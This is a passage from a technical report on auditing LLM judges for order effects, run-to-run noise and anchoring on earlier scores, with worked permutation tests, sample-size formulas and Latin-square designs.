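For Claude, the squares added 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 points. For Gemini, the differences were between −0.5 and −0.1 points, within the simulation's noise. The squares help when acceptance depends strongly on the slot, and Gemini's depends on it less because its first-slot effect nearly cancels the carryover that later items receive. Even for Claude, most of the unevenness is in the first slot, so the benefit shrinks as lists get longer.

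Fitting the model to random orders did about as well as the squares or better, and combining the two added little. The simulations left out plain rotation, which puts each item first equally often, so they don't show how much of the gain came from balancing neighbours.

Judges that rank items about equally well can differ in how much item order affects which items pass a score threshold. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) compared five models trained to score up to 20 passages per prompt. The models ranked passages almost equally well, but when the order of the passages changed, the overlap between the sets that passed the threshold averaged 0.66 for the least stable model and 0.84 for the most stable.

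### Comparing two groups of items

The usual way to decide which of two sources, such as two chatbots, produces better items is to compare their average acceptance rates. This can give the wrong answer if quality varies more in one source than in the other, because the curve that turns logits into probabilities isn't straight.

Take two groups of two items, both with a mean quality of −1 logit:

| Group | Qualities in logits | Chances of acceptance | Average chance |
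|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 and +1 | 4.7% and 73.1% | 38.9% |
| B | −1 and −1 | 26.9% and 26.9% | 26.9% |

Group A appears 12 points better even though the two groups have the same mean quality. Moving from −1 to +1 adds 46 points, but moving from −1 to −3 subtracts only 22, because the curve flattens near zero. The curve also flattens near 100%, so if group A had qualities of −1 and +3 and group B had +1 and +1, group A would appear 12 points worse.

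Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal mean quality, one widely spread and the other tightly clustered. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them 18.1% of the time with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. Adding batches makes this worse because random noise shrinks while the error from the curve stays the same. With 150 batches, the average favoured the more varied group in 98.1% of simulations, whereas an unbiased average would favour it in 50%.

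Williams squares didn't help, and the figure with them was 98.5%. The example above shows why. It contains no order effects, so a balanced design has nothing to cancel. The error arises when the analyst averages the probabilities.

Fitting the model avoids this by estimating each item's quality in logits and averaging those estimates. In the same simulations, the standard test based on the fitted model gave false positives 3.8–5.5% of the time. When one group truly was better by 0.4 logits and the spreads were equal, the test detected the difference about as often as the simple average did. When three earlier verdicts influenced the simulated judge but the fitted model allowed for only one, the test's false positive rate was still only 5.5% after 150 batches, against 70.5% for the average.

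Whether the average is wrong depends on the question. A funder who wants to know which group contains more acceptable proposals should compare acceptance rates, and in the example group A really does contain more. Averaging logits has an odd feature of its own, since a rise from 98% to 99.9% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 95%. (A later section covers other effects of bounded scales.)

The method is also unreliable when a judge always accepts or always rejects an item, because the best-fitting estimate of that item's quality is then infinite. The analyst has to add an assumption that keeps the estimates finite, and the result can depend on which assumption is chosen. Li and Ding had to add one in their test on real data, where the three judges rated whether each of 30 pairs of statistical terms was a meaningful association. Half the pairs came from an established method and half from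 a newer one, which an earlier human assessment had favoured.

| Judge | Simple average | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | favours the newer method | favours the newer method |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no clear difference | favours the newer method |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | favours the older method | no clear difference |

The fitted model agrees better with the human assessment, but this is weak evidence that the model is right, because the assessment comes from the 2020 paper that introduced the newer method. Li was the first author of that paper. Gemini accepted 86% of the pairs overall and gave a unanimous verdict on 60%, so its verdicts contained little information about the difference between the methods.

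### Peer answers and old scores

A judge's prompt can also contain information about an item beyond the item itself. In a system of several AI agents, for example, the judge may receive the agents' discussion along with the final answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), an agent answered a question, read six answers attributed to other people, and answered again. Six judges then rated the final answer both with and without those peer answers in the prompt.

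The judges responded in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Mistral-7B rated the final answer higher when it saw that all the peers were right and lower when they were all wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no change. These shifts partly cancel, so a panel average could hide them. The measure doesn't record whether the rated answer agreed with the peers, so it can't show whether a judge was following them, contrasting the answer with theirs or using them as evidence. Guerra and colleagues suggest first rating the answer without the discussion, then reporting whether the discussion changes the rating.

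Old scores can have a similar effect. Some systems ask a model to revise a rejected answer and leave the earlier score in the judge's prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), using eight judges and 20 fixed texts, scored from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4. They compared a plain prompt with one that called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a random earlier score below 4. The added information lowered the average score for seven of the eight judges. It cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

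In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, the size of the old score hardly mattered. The judge may have been responding to being told that the text had failed before, rather than to the score itself. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the attempt number and the score always appeared together.

Old verdicts also made errors harder to correct. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge 222 commercial messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it judged them afresh and 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. On messages the classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1 changed 10% of its correct verdicts to a wrong label when that label was added to the prompt. A warning to ignore the old information prevented the average loss of accuracy on these messages, but it didn't reduce the drop in score in a separate test on a summary.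 Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger. Reordering the items can't fix this, and the simplest remedy is to leave old labels and scores out of the prompt.

### When to rate each item alone

Rating each item in a fresh context removes the influence of neighbouring items and earlier verdicts. It is the better choice when each verdict matters on its own, as when a judge grades a student or removes a comment, and when many items are borderline. It also suits checklists. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judging several criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller of the two judges more likely to mark a criterion as met.

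The extra cost of rating items separately comes mostly from repeating the instructions, because the judge reads each item once either way. Many providers charge less for text at the start of a prompt if they have recently processed and stored (cached) it. Xie and Alanwar give formulas for the cost per item, ignoring output and the one-time cost of caching the instructions. Let S be the length of the instructions in tokens, L the length of an item in tokens, k the number of items in a batch and c the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price. The example uses S = 2,000, L = 200, k = 25 and c = 0.1.

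| Method | Input cost per item | Example, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no cache | S + L | 2,200 |
| Alone, cached instructions | cS + L | 400 |
| Batch, no cache | S/k + L | 280 |
| Batch, cached instructions | cS/k + L | 208 |

Rating each item in its own prompt costs about twice as much as the cheapest batch if the shared text is cached, and would cost more than ten times as much without caching. For items of 2,000 tokens, such as short proposals, rating them alone with caching would cost about 10% more than the cheapest batch. Caching only saves money if all the shared text comes before the item, and some providers only cache instructions above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. Rating a batch in nine different orders would cost nine times as much as rating it once, and over half of the changed decisions would remain.

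Rating items alone doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. In four of Xie and Alanwar's ten combinations of model and task, when the verdict on an item rated alone differed from its majority verdict across 15 random batches, the majority verdict matched the human label more than half the time. Their larger models also separated harmful from harmless comments slightly better in batches, because they gave many comments the same score when judging them alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 was lenient toward the first proposal, so it may also be lenient toward items rated alone, which are always first. A fresh context also doesn't remove the error in group comparisons, because that error comes from averaging probabilities.

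If the task is to choose among items, the judge may need to see them together. The auditor can randomise the order and fit a model to the results, or train the judge to depend less on order. Frohmann and colleagues trained a model to do this by penalising differences between a passage's scores in different orders. One run of their model gave more stable selections than averaging ten runs of a model without this training.

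Before choosing a method, an auditor can measure the effect of batching by having the judge rate the same items in two random sets of batches and counting the verdicts that change. This requires no human labels. Hida and colleagues also recommend judging an initial sample of items one at a time, as a reference for the batched verdicts.

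## How can an order effect be told apart from chance?

A changed verdict after a swap is evidence of an order effect only if swaps change the judge's verdicts more often than rerunning the same prompt does. An audit therefore needs repeats as well as swaps. A permutation test can then show whether the judge favors one slot more than chance would explain. If swapping changes the verdict in 30% of pairs, detecting a 60:40 lean among those takes about 650 pairs in total.

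### How often does the same prompt give a different verdict?

Language models normally pick each token partly at random. Developers can turn this off by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, but some noise remains. One known cause is that servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. This can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

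In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the most common verdict for their question. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of questions. About three in ten questions got the same verdict in every run, while 28% got a different verdict from their most common one in more than a fifth of runs. At temperature zero, the average disagreement fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

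These figures overstate the noise if order matters, because Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between runs. The paper uses "A" both for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote and for the answer shown first, so a verdict that never changes across runs could mean either that the judge firmly prefers one answer or that it always picks the same position.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement of variation between runs because it kept the order fixed. Four judges compared answers from ten chat models with a reference answer, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. The table gives the probability that two runs of the same prompt disagree.

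| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, all the changes between runs on Arena-Hard came from 12.5% of the comparisons. Two runs disagreed on those about 40% of the time, which is about 5% of all comparisons. That noise is small compared with the 24–44% of verdicts that changed with order in the advertising study, but it would account for half the changes if a judge's verdict flipped on only 10% of pairs.

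Ayyagari also swapped the order of the answers, on 80 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5's repeat noise was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same chat model won overall in both. Ayyagari concludes that this rules out position bias for this pair of models, which is too strong because equal noise in the two orders doesn't show that the verdicts were the same. A judge that always picked the first slot would have no noise in either order. The stable overall winner does rule out a judge that ignores the answers, but individual verdicts could still have changed with the order, and Ayyagari doesn't count those changes.

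### Noise that varies with the server

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, set pass marks for a judge's stability before collecting data, and the judge failed them. They had planned to study how well a model can tell from partly finished solutions whether the final answer will be correct, but never got that far. In one test, they had the judge rank ten candidate solutions and reran 100 identical requests the next day. The ranking stayed the same for 78 requests, below the required 99. The audit logged 52,988 request attempts, but Zhu and Zhang stress that this is not the sample size, since the main results rest on 100 replayed requests and 31 groups of solutions.

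Matching a full ranking of ten solutions is a strict test, because swapping just two neighbours counts as a failure. The top choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 replays, as did 98.6% of the pairwise orderings. Many solutions were also nearly tied, so tiny changes could reorder them.

In a follow-up, waiting a day between runs made little difference. Typical agreement between two runs was 80.5% on the same day and 80.0% across days. But over five later days, typical same-day agreement varied from 78.0% to 82.5%, and Zhu and Zhang recorded nothing that would have identified the worst day in advance. On a server they controlled, two runs disagreed on 1.3% of rankings when the server was quiet and on 10.8% when it was handling eight other streams of requests.

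A change on the server can look like an order effect (see the section on counterbalanced designs). On a server like this one, swaps run at a busy midday would produce about eight times as many changes as repeats run on a quiet night, even if order had no effect.

To keep a steady drift in the judge's behavior from being mistaken for an order effect, the auditor can interleave the two orders. For each pair of answers X and Y, the auditor makes four calls close together, presenting the answers as XY, YX, YX, XY or as YX, XY, XY, YX. A coin toss decides which pattern each pair gets. Both orders then have the same average position in the sequence, so the drift cancels out when they are compared. The auditor can also compare the two calls made in the same order to see how much the judge's results vary without a swap.

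Caching can also distort the comparison. If a provider returns a stored reply to a repeated prompt, the judge looks more consistent across repeats than it is, while the swapped prompt is new text and gets a fresh reply. Ayyagari took no steps to prevent caching and so treats the measured noise as a lower bound, but suggests adding a meaningless string to each prompt to avoid cached replies.

### What repeats add to a swap

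Let p₁ be the chance that the judge picks X when X comes first and p₂ the chance when X comes second, leaving ties aside. Then

chance that two runs in the same order disagree = 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂)

chance that the two orders disagree = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

The swap rate minus the average of the two repeat rates equals (p₁ − p₂)². The dress-code answer in the first section won 80% of the time when it came first as "A" and 40% when it came second as "B". Repeated judgments would disagree 32% of the time in the first order and 48% in the second, for an average of 40%. Judgments in opposite orders would disagree 56% of the time. The difference is 16 percentage points, which matches (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16.

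An order effect raises the rate of changed verdicts only by its square, so an effect of 10 percentage points adds just one point, which an auditor could easily miss. It works much better to compare how often the judge picks the first slot in both orders with how often it picks the second slot in both. If the judge picks a given response with probability p₁ when it is shown first and p₂ when it is shown second, these rates are p₁(1 − p₂) and p₂(1 − p₁), and they differ by p₁ − p₂. The same 10-point effect therefore appears as a 10-point gap, provided it favours the same slot on most pairs.

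### The permutation test, step by step

A permutation test compares the observed result with every result that would have been equally likely if order had no effect. Suppose a judge compares 40 pairs of answers, once in each order. It picks the same answer both times for 30 pairs. Of the ten inconsistent pairs, it picks the first slot both times for eight and the second slot both times for two.

1. **Null hypothesis.** For every pair, the judge is as likely to pick X when X comes first as when X comes second.
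2. **What may be exchanged.** Each pair has one verdict from each order, recorded as the answer chosen and not as the slot. Under the null hypothesis, both verdicts come from the same distribution, so the record would have been equally likely with the two verdicts exchanged.
3. **What an exchange does.** If the verdicts agree, it changes nothing. If they differ, it turns "first slot both times" into "second slot both times", or the reverse.
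4. **Statistic.** The number of pairs favouring the first slot minus the number favouring the second is 8 − 2 = 6.
5. **Reference distribution.** Ten inconsistent pairs can each go either way, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely arrangements.
6. **p-value.** Eight or more pairs favour the first slot in 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 arrangements, and eight or more favour the second in another 56. The two-sided p-value is 112/1,024 = 0.109.

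If order had no effect, a split at least this uneven would therefore occur about one time in nine. This is weak evidence of an order effect, but it doesn't show that there is none. With a split of nine pairs to one, the p-value would have been 0.021.

This calculation is the same as the sign test, which checks whether pluses outnumber minuses in a set of differences by more than a fair coin would produce. It is also the exact form of McNemar's test, a 1947 method for comparing two yes/no results on the same subjects. Here the subjects are the pairs, and the results are whether the judge picked X in each order. A common shortcut for McNemar's test computes (8 − 2)²/(8 + 2) = 3.6 and uses a large-sample approximation to get a p-value of 0.058. With so few pairs, that p-value is only about half the exact one, so counting the arrangements is better.

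A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. On the summaries in the second section, DeepSeek-V4-Flash split 68 to 38 toward the second slot. That split has a p-value of about 0.005 if the comparisons are independent, but the model's fitted push was small.

### Any effect, a net lean, or a lean on new pairs?

The evidence needed to tell an order effect from chance depends on whether the question is about individual pairs, whether the judge favors one slot overall, or pairs the judge hasn't seen. It also depends on whether the judge always returns the same verdict on the same prompt.

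| Question | Judge with no noise | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does order matter for any pair? | One changed verdict proves it | Swaps must change more verdicts than repeats do |
| Is there a net lean on these pairs? | The counts give the answer | Permutation test on the direction of the changes |
| Would the lean hold on new pairs? | Sign test, if the pairs are a random sample | Sign test, if the pairs are a random sample |

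If a judge has no noise, even one changed verdict after a swap must be due to the swap, so no p-value is needed to show an order effect. The split of eight against two is also exact for those ten pairs. The p-value of 0.109 still matters if the auditor wants to know whether the judge would lean the same way on other pairs, because chance affects which pairs were chosen.

Order can also affect a judge's choices on many pairs without favoring either position overall. If the ten pairs had split evenly, five toward the first position and five toward the second, the test above would give a p-value of 1, even if the judge had no noise and order certainly affected all ten. GPT-5.4 came close to an even split in the advertising study. Testing whether the order effect truly differs between pairs means testing for an interaction, which requires the designs in the next section.

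### Which verdicts may be exchanged?

To test one particular pair, an auditor can run it many times in each order and permute the verdicts between the two orders. Suppose response X wins 8 of 10 runs when it comes first and 4 of 10 when it comes second. Of all the ways to divide the 20 verdicts into two groups of ten, 17% produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.17), so even a 40-point difference could be luck. With the same win rates over twice as many runs (16 of 20 and 8 of 20), the p-value is 0.022.

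With several pairs, the auditor should shuffle verdicts only within each pair. X may be far better than its rival in one pair and far worse in another, and shuffling verdicts between pairs would add this difference in quality to the noise. The test could then miss a real order effect, or show a false one if failed calls had left more "X first" verdicts on the pairs that X wins easily.

In a permutation test, verdicts that share a cause have to be relabelled together. Zhu and Zhang collected their follow-up data in ten sessions, five on each of two days. To test whether the day mattered, they relabelled whole sessions, because calls in the same session share the state of the server. There are 252 ways to assign five sessions to each day, and 98% of them gave a difference between same-day and cross-day agreement at least as large as the observed one, so the test gave no evidence that the day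 mattered.

In an audit, several pairs of answers often share a question. If something about the question makes the judge favour the first slot, it may affect all of those pairs. The safe approach is to add up the judge's lean towards the first slot within each question, then reverse the sign of each question's total as a unit. Ten inconsistent pairs from only three questions then allow eight arrangements instead of 1,024, and the two-sided p-value can't go below 0.25.

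Clustering also reduces the information in a large sample. With m pairs per question and a correlation of r between them, the effective sample size is roughly the number of pairs divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 15 pairs per question, as in SAGE, and a correlation of 0.1, 650 pairs give about as much information as 270 independent pairs.

### When every item shares the same wording

The wording of a prompt can make all the verdicts in a study correlated. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) examines surveys in which language models simulate shoppers' answers about whether a product interests them. These surveys use the same set of prompt paraphrases for every simulated shopper to avoid depending on one phrasing.

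Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers into two sets with no real difference in meaning. They drew ten paraphrases from each set, showed them to 50 simulated shoppers, and ran a sign test with one difference per shopper. A valid test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The sign test did so 31–71% of the time for nine of their ten models (the tenth always answered "yes"). A paraphrase that appeals to one shopper tends to appeal to the others too, so the 50 differences are not independent.

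They also give a proof that the sign test rejects too often whenever paraphrases have a shared effect, because that effect makes the number of shoppers who prefer one message vary more than the test assumes. They rely on the same reasoning and on experiments for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the sizes of the differences. The proof has a gap, since its equations give both messages the same paraphrase effects, which would cancel in the comparison. The argument needs separate effects for each message, as in the sneaker experiment.

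Their alternative is a permutation test that treats each paraphrase as the unit of analysis. For each paraphrase, the test averages the difference across all shoppers, then randomly reverses the signs of these averages. In the same setting, its false positive rate was 2–8%.

For judges, pairs of answers take the place of shoppers and versions of the judging prompt take the place of paraphrases. Running both orders under each version cancels anything that makes an answer look better in both slots. It doesn't cancel a version's own push toward one slot, which affects every pair judged with it. An audit with one prompt can therefore support a conclusion about that prompt, however many pairs it covers. To generalise to other wordings, the auditor needs several versions and has to reverse signs by version. Five are too few, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, while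 six allow 0.031. (Helm and Priebe report some rejections at the 5% level with five paraphrases, which an exact calculation could not produce.)

### Testing written judgements

Permutation tests also work on text, which is useful when a generative reward model's reasons matter as well as its verdict. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes one such method, distribution-based perturbation analysis. It samples several outputs from the original prompt and the same number from a changed prompt, converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes how similar the outputs are. The test statistic measures how much the similarities between the two groups differ from those within the original group.

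To get a p-value, the method pools the outputs, divides them at random into two new groups, and recalculates the similarity scores and the distance between the groups. It shuffles the outputs rather than the similarity scores because the scores aren't independent, since each output contributes to many of them. In a test with a medical question, telling GPT-4 to act as a comedian gave a distance of 0.32, with a p-value below 0.001. Telling it to act as a doctor gave a distance of 0.22, which was not distinguishable from chance. Distances between small samples are rarely zero, so a distance is hard to interpret until the auditor compares it with the shuffled results.

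Before testing for an order effect, the auditor should replace the labels "Response A" and "Response B" in the judge's text with fixed names for the answers. Otherwise the test could detect a harmless difference, because even a perfectly fair judge will write "Response A is better" in one order and "Response B is better" in the other. Even then, a judge may discuss the answers in the order it reads them, so a significant result doesn't prove that the reasons changed in substance. The test can also miss changes that the similarity measure doesn't pick up.

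### Many tests and the smallest possible p-value

Testing 80 pairs separately at the 5% level will produce about four false alarms if order has no effect. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues use, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.05/80 = 0.000625. Holm's method gives the same protection and can find more effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/80, the next with 0.05/79, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

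Such thresholds can't be reached with too few runs. With n runs in each order, the smallest possible two-sided p-value for one pair is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n of the 2n runs. For five runs per order, that is 2/252, or about 0.008, even if the verdict reverses completely when the order is swapped. An auditor with 80 pairs needs at least seven runs per order, which can give a p-value as low as 0.00058.

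When there are too many arrangements to list, software draws a random sample of them. If c of the B random arrangements are at least as extreme as the real data, the usual p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). Adding 1 to each count includes the real data, which is also a possible arrangement, and keeps the p-value above zero. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* used 99,999 draws, so no p-value could be below 0.00001. Its Holm-adjusted p-value for the effect of stricter instructions on one judge was 0.00002, the minimum for a family of two tests, so the true value could be much smaller.

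### How many pairs does an audit need?

Only inconsistent pairs carry information about a net lean in these tests, so the auditor has to plan for enough of them. Let s be the share of inconsistent pairs that favour the more popular slot. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lean at the two-sided 5% level, the number of inconsistent pairs needed is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(s(1 − s)))² / (s − 0.5)².

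For a 60:40 split, this gives (0.98 + 0.41)²/0.01, or 194 inconsistent pairs. If 30% of pairs are inconsistent, the audit needs 194/0.3, or roughly 650 pairs and 1,300 calls. The table also shows the push in logits, b, that would produce each split, calculated from the earlier rule that the ratio of the two counts is e^(2b).

| Split | Push (b) | Inconsistent pairs | All pairs, if 30% are inconsistent | All pairs, if 10% are inconsistent |
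|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 0.10 | 783 | 2,610 | 7,830 |
| 60:40 | 0.20 | 194 | 647 | 1,940 |
| 70:30 | 0.42 | 47 | 157 | 470 |
| 80:20 | 0.69 | 20 | 67 | 200 |

An order effect of 0.20 logits raises the first slot's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 55%, so 650 pairs are enough to detect a fairly weak effect. The strong order effects in the second section would show up in a few dozen pairs. Exact tests need slightly more pairs than the formula gives, and tests on clustered pairs need even more.

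Noise also increases the number of inconsistent pairs an audit needs, because changes caused by noise alone split evenly between the slots. If order causes half the inconsistencies, with a 70:30 split, and noise causes the rest, the overall split is 60:40. The audit then needs 194 inconsistent pairs, instead of the 47 it would need for a 70:30 split.

With a fixed number of calls, an auditor usually learns more about a general lean from new pairs than from repeats of old ones. Repeats are still needed to measure noise and to draw conclusions about a particular pair. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and 15 runs to match it 90% of the time on questions with noisier verdicts.

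### Judging an answer against itself

Another control is to have the judge compare an answer with itself, as in the earlier test that Nemotron-3-Nano often failed. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* calls a judge's preference between exact duplicates "dark current", after the weak signal that light sensors give even in darkness.

Its main experiment gave each judge two identical copies of each of 102 answers from RewardBench 2 and allowed ties. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B called a tie every time, under both neutral and strict instructions. Their true rate of preferring one copy could still be above zero. If it were 2.9%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no preferences in 102 trials, so 2.9% is the usual upper limit. In a later run with neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b preferred one of the copies in 2 of 102 trials. The upper limit on its rate was 6.0%, too high to confirm that the rate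 was below the study's threshold of 5%.

A judge may tie on duplicate answers simply because it recognises identical text, so a clean result on duplicates is weak evidence of how it treats different answers. Llama-3.1-8B tied on all 40 pairs of ordinary duplicates. But when the study gave it 60 pairs of answers that met the same checklist items in different wording, it picked the same slot in both orders on 58 of them.

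The false preference rate can also depend on the kind of duplicate. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 80 comparisons where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Combining these with the ordinary duplicates would have given a false preference rate of 67%, even though the problem appeared only with blank input.

A judge can also pass the test on duplicates by calling ties too readily, so the study tested the same judges on pairs where the benchmark named a better answer. Under neutral instructions, Qwen2.5-32B picked that answer 82.4% of the time and called one tie in 204 comparisons. Under strict instructions, it called 67 ties and picked the benchmark's answer only 58.8% of the time, though its record on duplicates was perfect under both sets of instructions.

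If a judge compares two copies of the same answer and the prompt forbids ties, it has to pick one, and a judge with no noise may pick "A" every time. This shows how the judge settles an exact tie, but not how strongly the slot affects its choice between different answers. Swapping the copies doesn't help, because it produces the same prompt.

Different answers of equal quality make a more realistic control, but someone has to verify that they are equal. The study left out 51 such pairs of ordinary text because nobody had checked them independently. Computer code is easier to check because software can confirm that two programs give the same output for every input in a stated range. Three judges compared 96 pairs of programs that passed this check, and they called every pair a tie in both orders.

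## Which designs detect an interaction between order and content?

An audit can detect an interaction between order and content by running the same pairs many times, or by comparing groups of pairs that differ in one known feature. Neither an ordinary swap nor a single Latin square can detect it. If the order effect differs between two groups by as much as its average size, detecting the difference takes four times as many calls as detecting the average effect, and a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

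### When the push differs between pairs

Most of the calculations so far gave the judge a single push b toward the first slot. An interaction means that b differs from pair to pair. For pair i, with answers X and Y,

logit of P(X wins when first) = qᵢ + bᵢ

logit of P(X wins when second) = qᵢ − bᵢ

Suppose b is +1 on pairs of essays and −1 on pairs of programs. When the answers are equally good, the judge picks the first slot in 73% of essay pairs and 27% of program pairs. With equal numbers of each, it picks the first slot 50% of the time overall, so it passes any test for a net preference for one slot.

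One swap gives two observations on a pair, and the pair has two unknowns, q and b, so some values of q and b always fit perfectly. That leaves no data to test whether b really differs between two pairs. With one verdict per order, each observation is also only a yes or a no, which gives very little information about either unknown.

Two patterns reveal an interaction without extra runs. If a judge without noise picks the first slot in both orders on one pair and the second slot in both orders on another, b must be positive on the former and negative on the latter. A noisy judge with no push toward either slot on any pair can't be inconsistent on more than half its pairs in the long run (ties aside). A higher rate of inconsistency, split evenly between first-slot and second-slot picks, therefore points to pushes in opposite directions on different pairs.

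Otherwise the auditor needs to run each pair repeatedly in both orders. With 20 runs in each order and win rates near 50%, the estimate of b for one pair has a standard error of about 0.32 logits. That is enough to tell +1 from −1, but not 0.3 from 0. To test whether b varies across 30 pairs, the auditor can square each estimate's distance from the average estimate, divide by the squared standard error and add up the results. If b is the same for every pair, the total should be about 29 and would exceed 43 only about 5% of the time.

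Grouping the pairs by a feature of their content avoids the repeats. As shown earlier, half the logarithm of the ratio between "first slot both times" and "second slot both times" estimates b. Here are invented counts for 80 inconsistent pairs:

| Content | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 30 | 10 | +0.55 |
| Programs | 12 | 28 | −0.42 |
| All pairs | 42 | 38 | +0.05 |

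The pushes differ by 0.97 logits (standard error 0.25), although the combined counts show almost no lean. This method can detect interactions only with features that the auditor recorded.

### Paired-comparison models with an order term

Statisticians built such effects into models of paired comparison long before AI judges existed. In 1952 Henry Scheffé published an analysis of variance for experiments in which people taste or examine two items in a set order and score how much they prefer one. The average score when item i comes before item j is

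αᵢ − αⱼ + γᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The α terms are the items' merits, γ is any part of the preference that a single scale of merit can't explain, and δ is the order effect for that pair. Four items make 12 ordered pairs, and their 12 average scores give 12 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information). The merits use three, the γ terms three, and the average order effect one. The remaining five are for differences in the order effect between pairs, which are the interaction. Scheffé's method needs several scores for each ordered pair, because otherwise no degrees of freedom are left to estimate the noise.

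Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977, as a multiplier γ on the odds:

P(i beats j when i is first) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + γπⱼ)

Here π = eʳ, where r is an item's score. The logit is therefore rᵢ − rⱼ − ln γ, so the multiplier γ corresponds to this report's b through b = −ln γ. To test for an interaction, an analyst fits the model once with a single γ and once with a separate γ for each kind of content, then checks whether the second version improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

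### What one Latin square confounds

A Latin square puts every answer in every slot, so it may seem to show whether some answers gain more than others from a good slot. But each combination of answer and slot occurs only once, in one particular order. For three answers under rotation (1 2 3, then 2 3 1, then 3 1 2), the combinations fall as follows:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
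| Answer 1 | first order | third order | second order |
| Answer 2 | second order | first order | third order |
| Answer 3 | third order | second order | first order |

Suppose answer 1 gains a point in slot 1, answer 2 in slot 2 and answer 3 in slot 3. All three gains occur in the first order, so the judge would look lenient in that call and normal in the other two. The auditor would have no reason to suspect an interaction.

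Counting degrees of freedom gives the general rule. One square of k answers produces k² scores.

| Source of variation | Degrees of freedom | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | k − 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Slots | k − 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Orders | k − 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Residual | (k − 1)(k − 2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | k² − 1 | 3 | 8 | 15 |

With k answers, the interaction between answers and slots has (k − 1)² degrees of freedom. For three answers that is 4, the sum of 2 for orders and 2 for the residual. For four answers it is 9, the sum of 3 for orders and 6 for the residual. Statisticians call two effects aliased when a design can't separate them. Here the interaction is aliased partly with the orders and partly with the residual, which the analyst would otherwise treat as noise. For two answers, it is aliased entirely with the difference between the two orders.

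Repeating the same three orders measures the noise directly, so the auditor can test whether the residual is larger than noise alone would produce. The other half of the interaction stays mixed with the orders however often they are repeated. Adding the three mirror-image orders (1 3 2, 3 2 1 and 2 1 3) separates the two, because each combination of answer and slot then occurs in two different orders. Of the 17 degrees of freedom in the 18 scores, orders take five, answers two, slots two and the interaction four, which leaves four for noise. For longer lists, many random orders serve the same purpose, since each answer then appears in each slot with the other answers arranged in different ways.

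### The dispute of 1935

In 1935 Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher, two founders of modern statistics, argued over how interactions affect a Latin square. Neyman told the Royal Statistical Society that the standard test was sound for randomized blocks, but that in a Latin square it could show differences between treatments when none existed on average. Fisher, who had promoted Latin squares, replied that Neyman had been "somewhat unwise in his choice of topics". Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, reworked the mathematics and found that an algebraic mistake had led Neyman to leave out the interactions between the treatments and the rows and columns.

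The standard test, the F-test, compares the variation between treatments with the residual variation. Neyman thought the residual variation in a Latin square would usually be too small when there is no average difference between treatments. With the missing terms restored, it can be too small or too large. Sabbaghi and Rubin give two three-by-three examples in which the treatments are equal on average. The expected residual variation is 252.07 in the first, compared with an expected treatment variation of 172.38, and 4.96 in the second, compared with 6.77.

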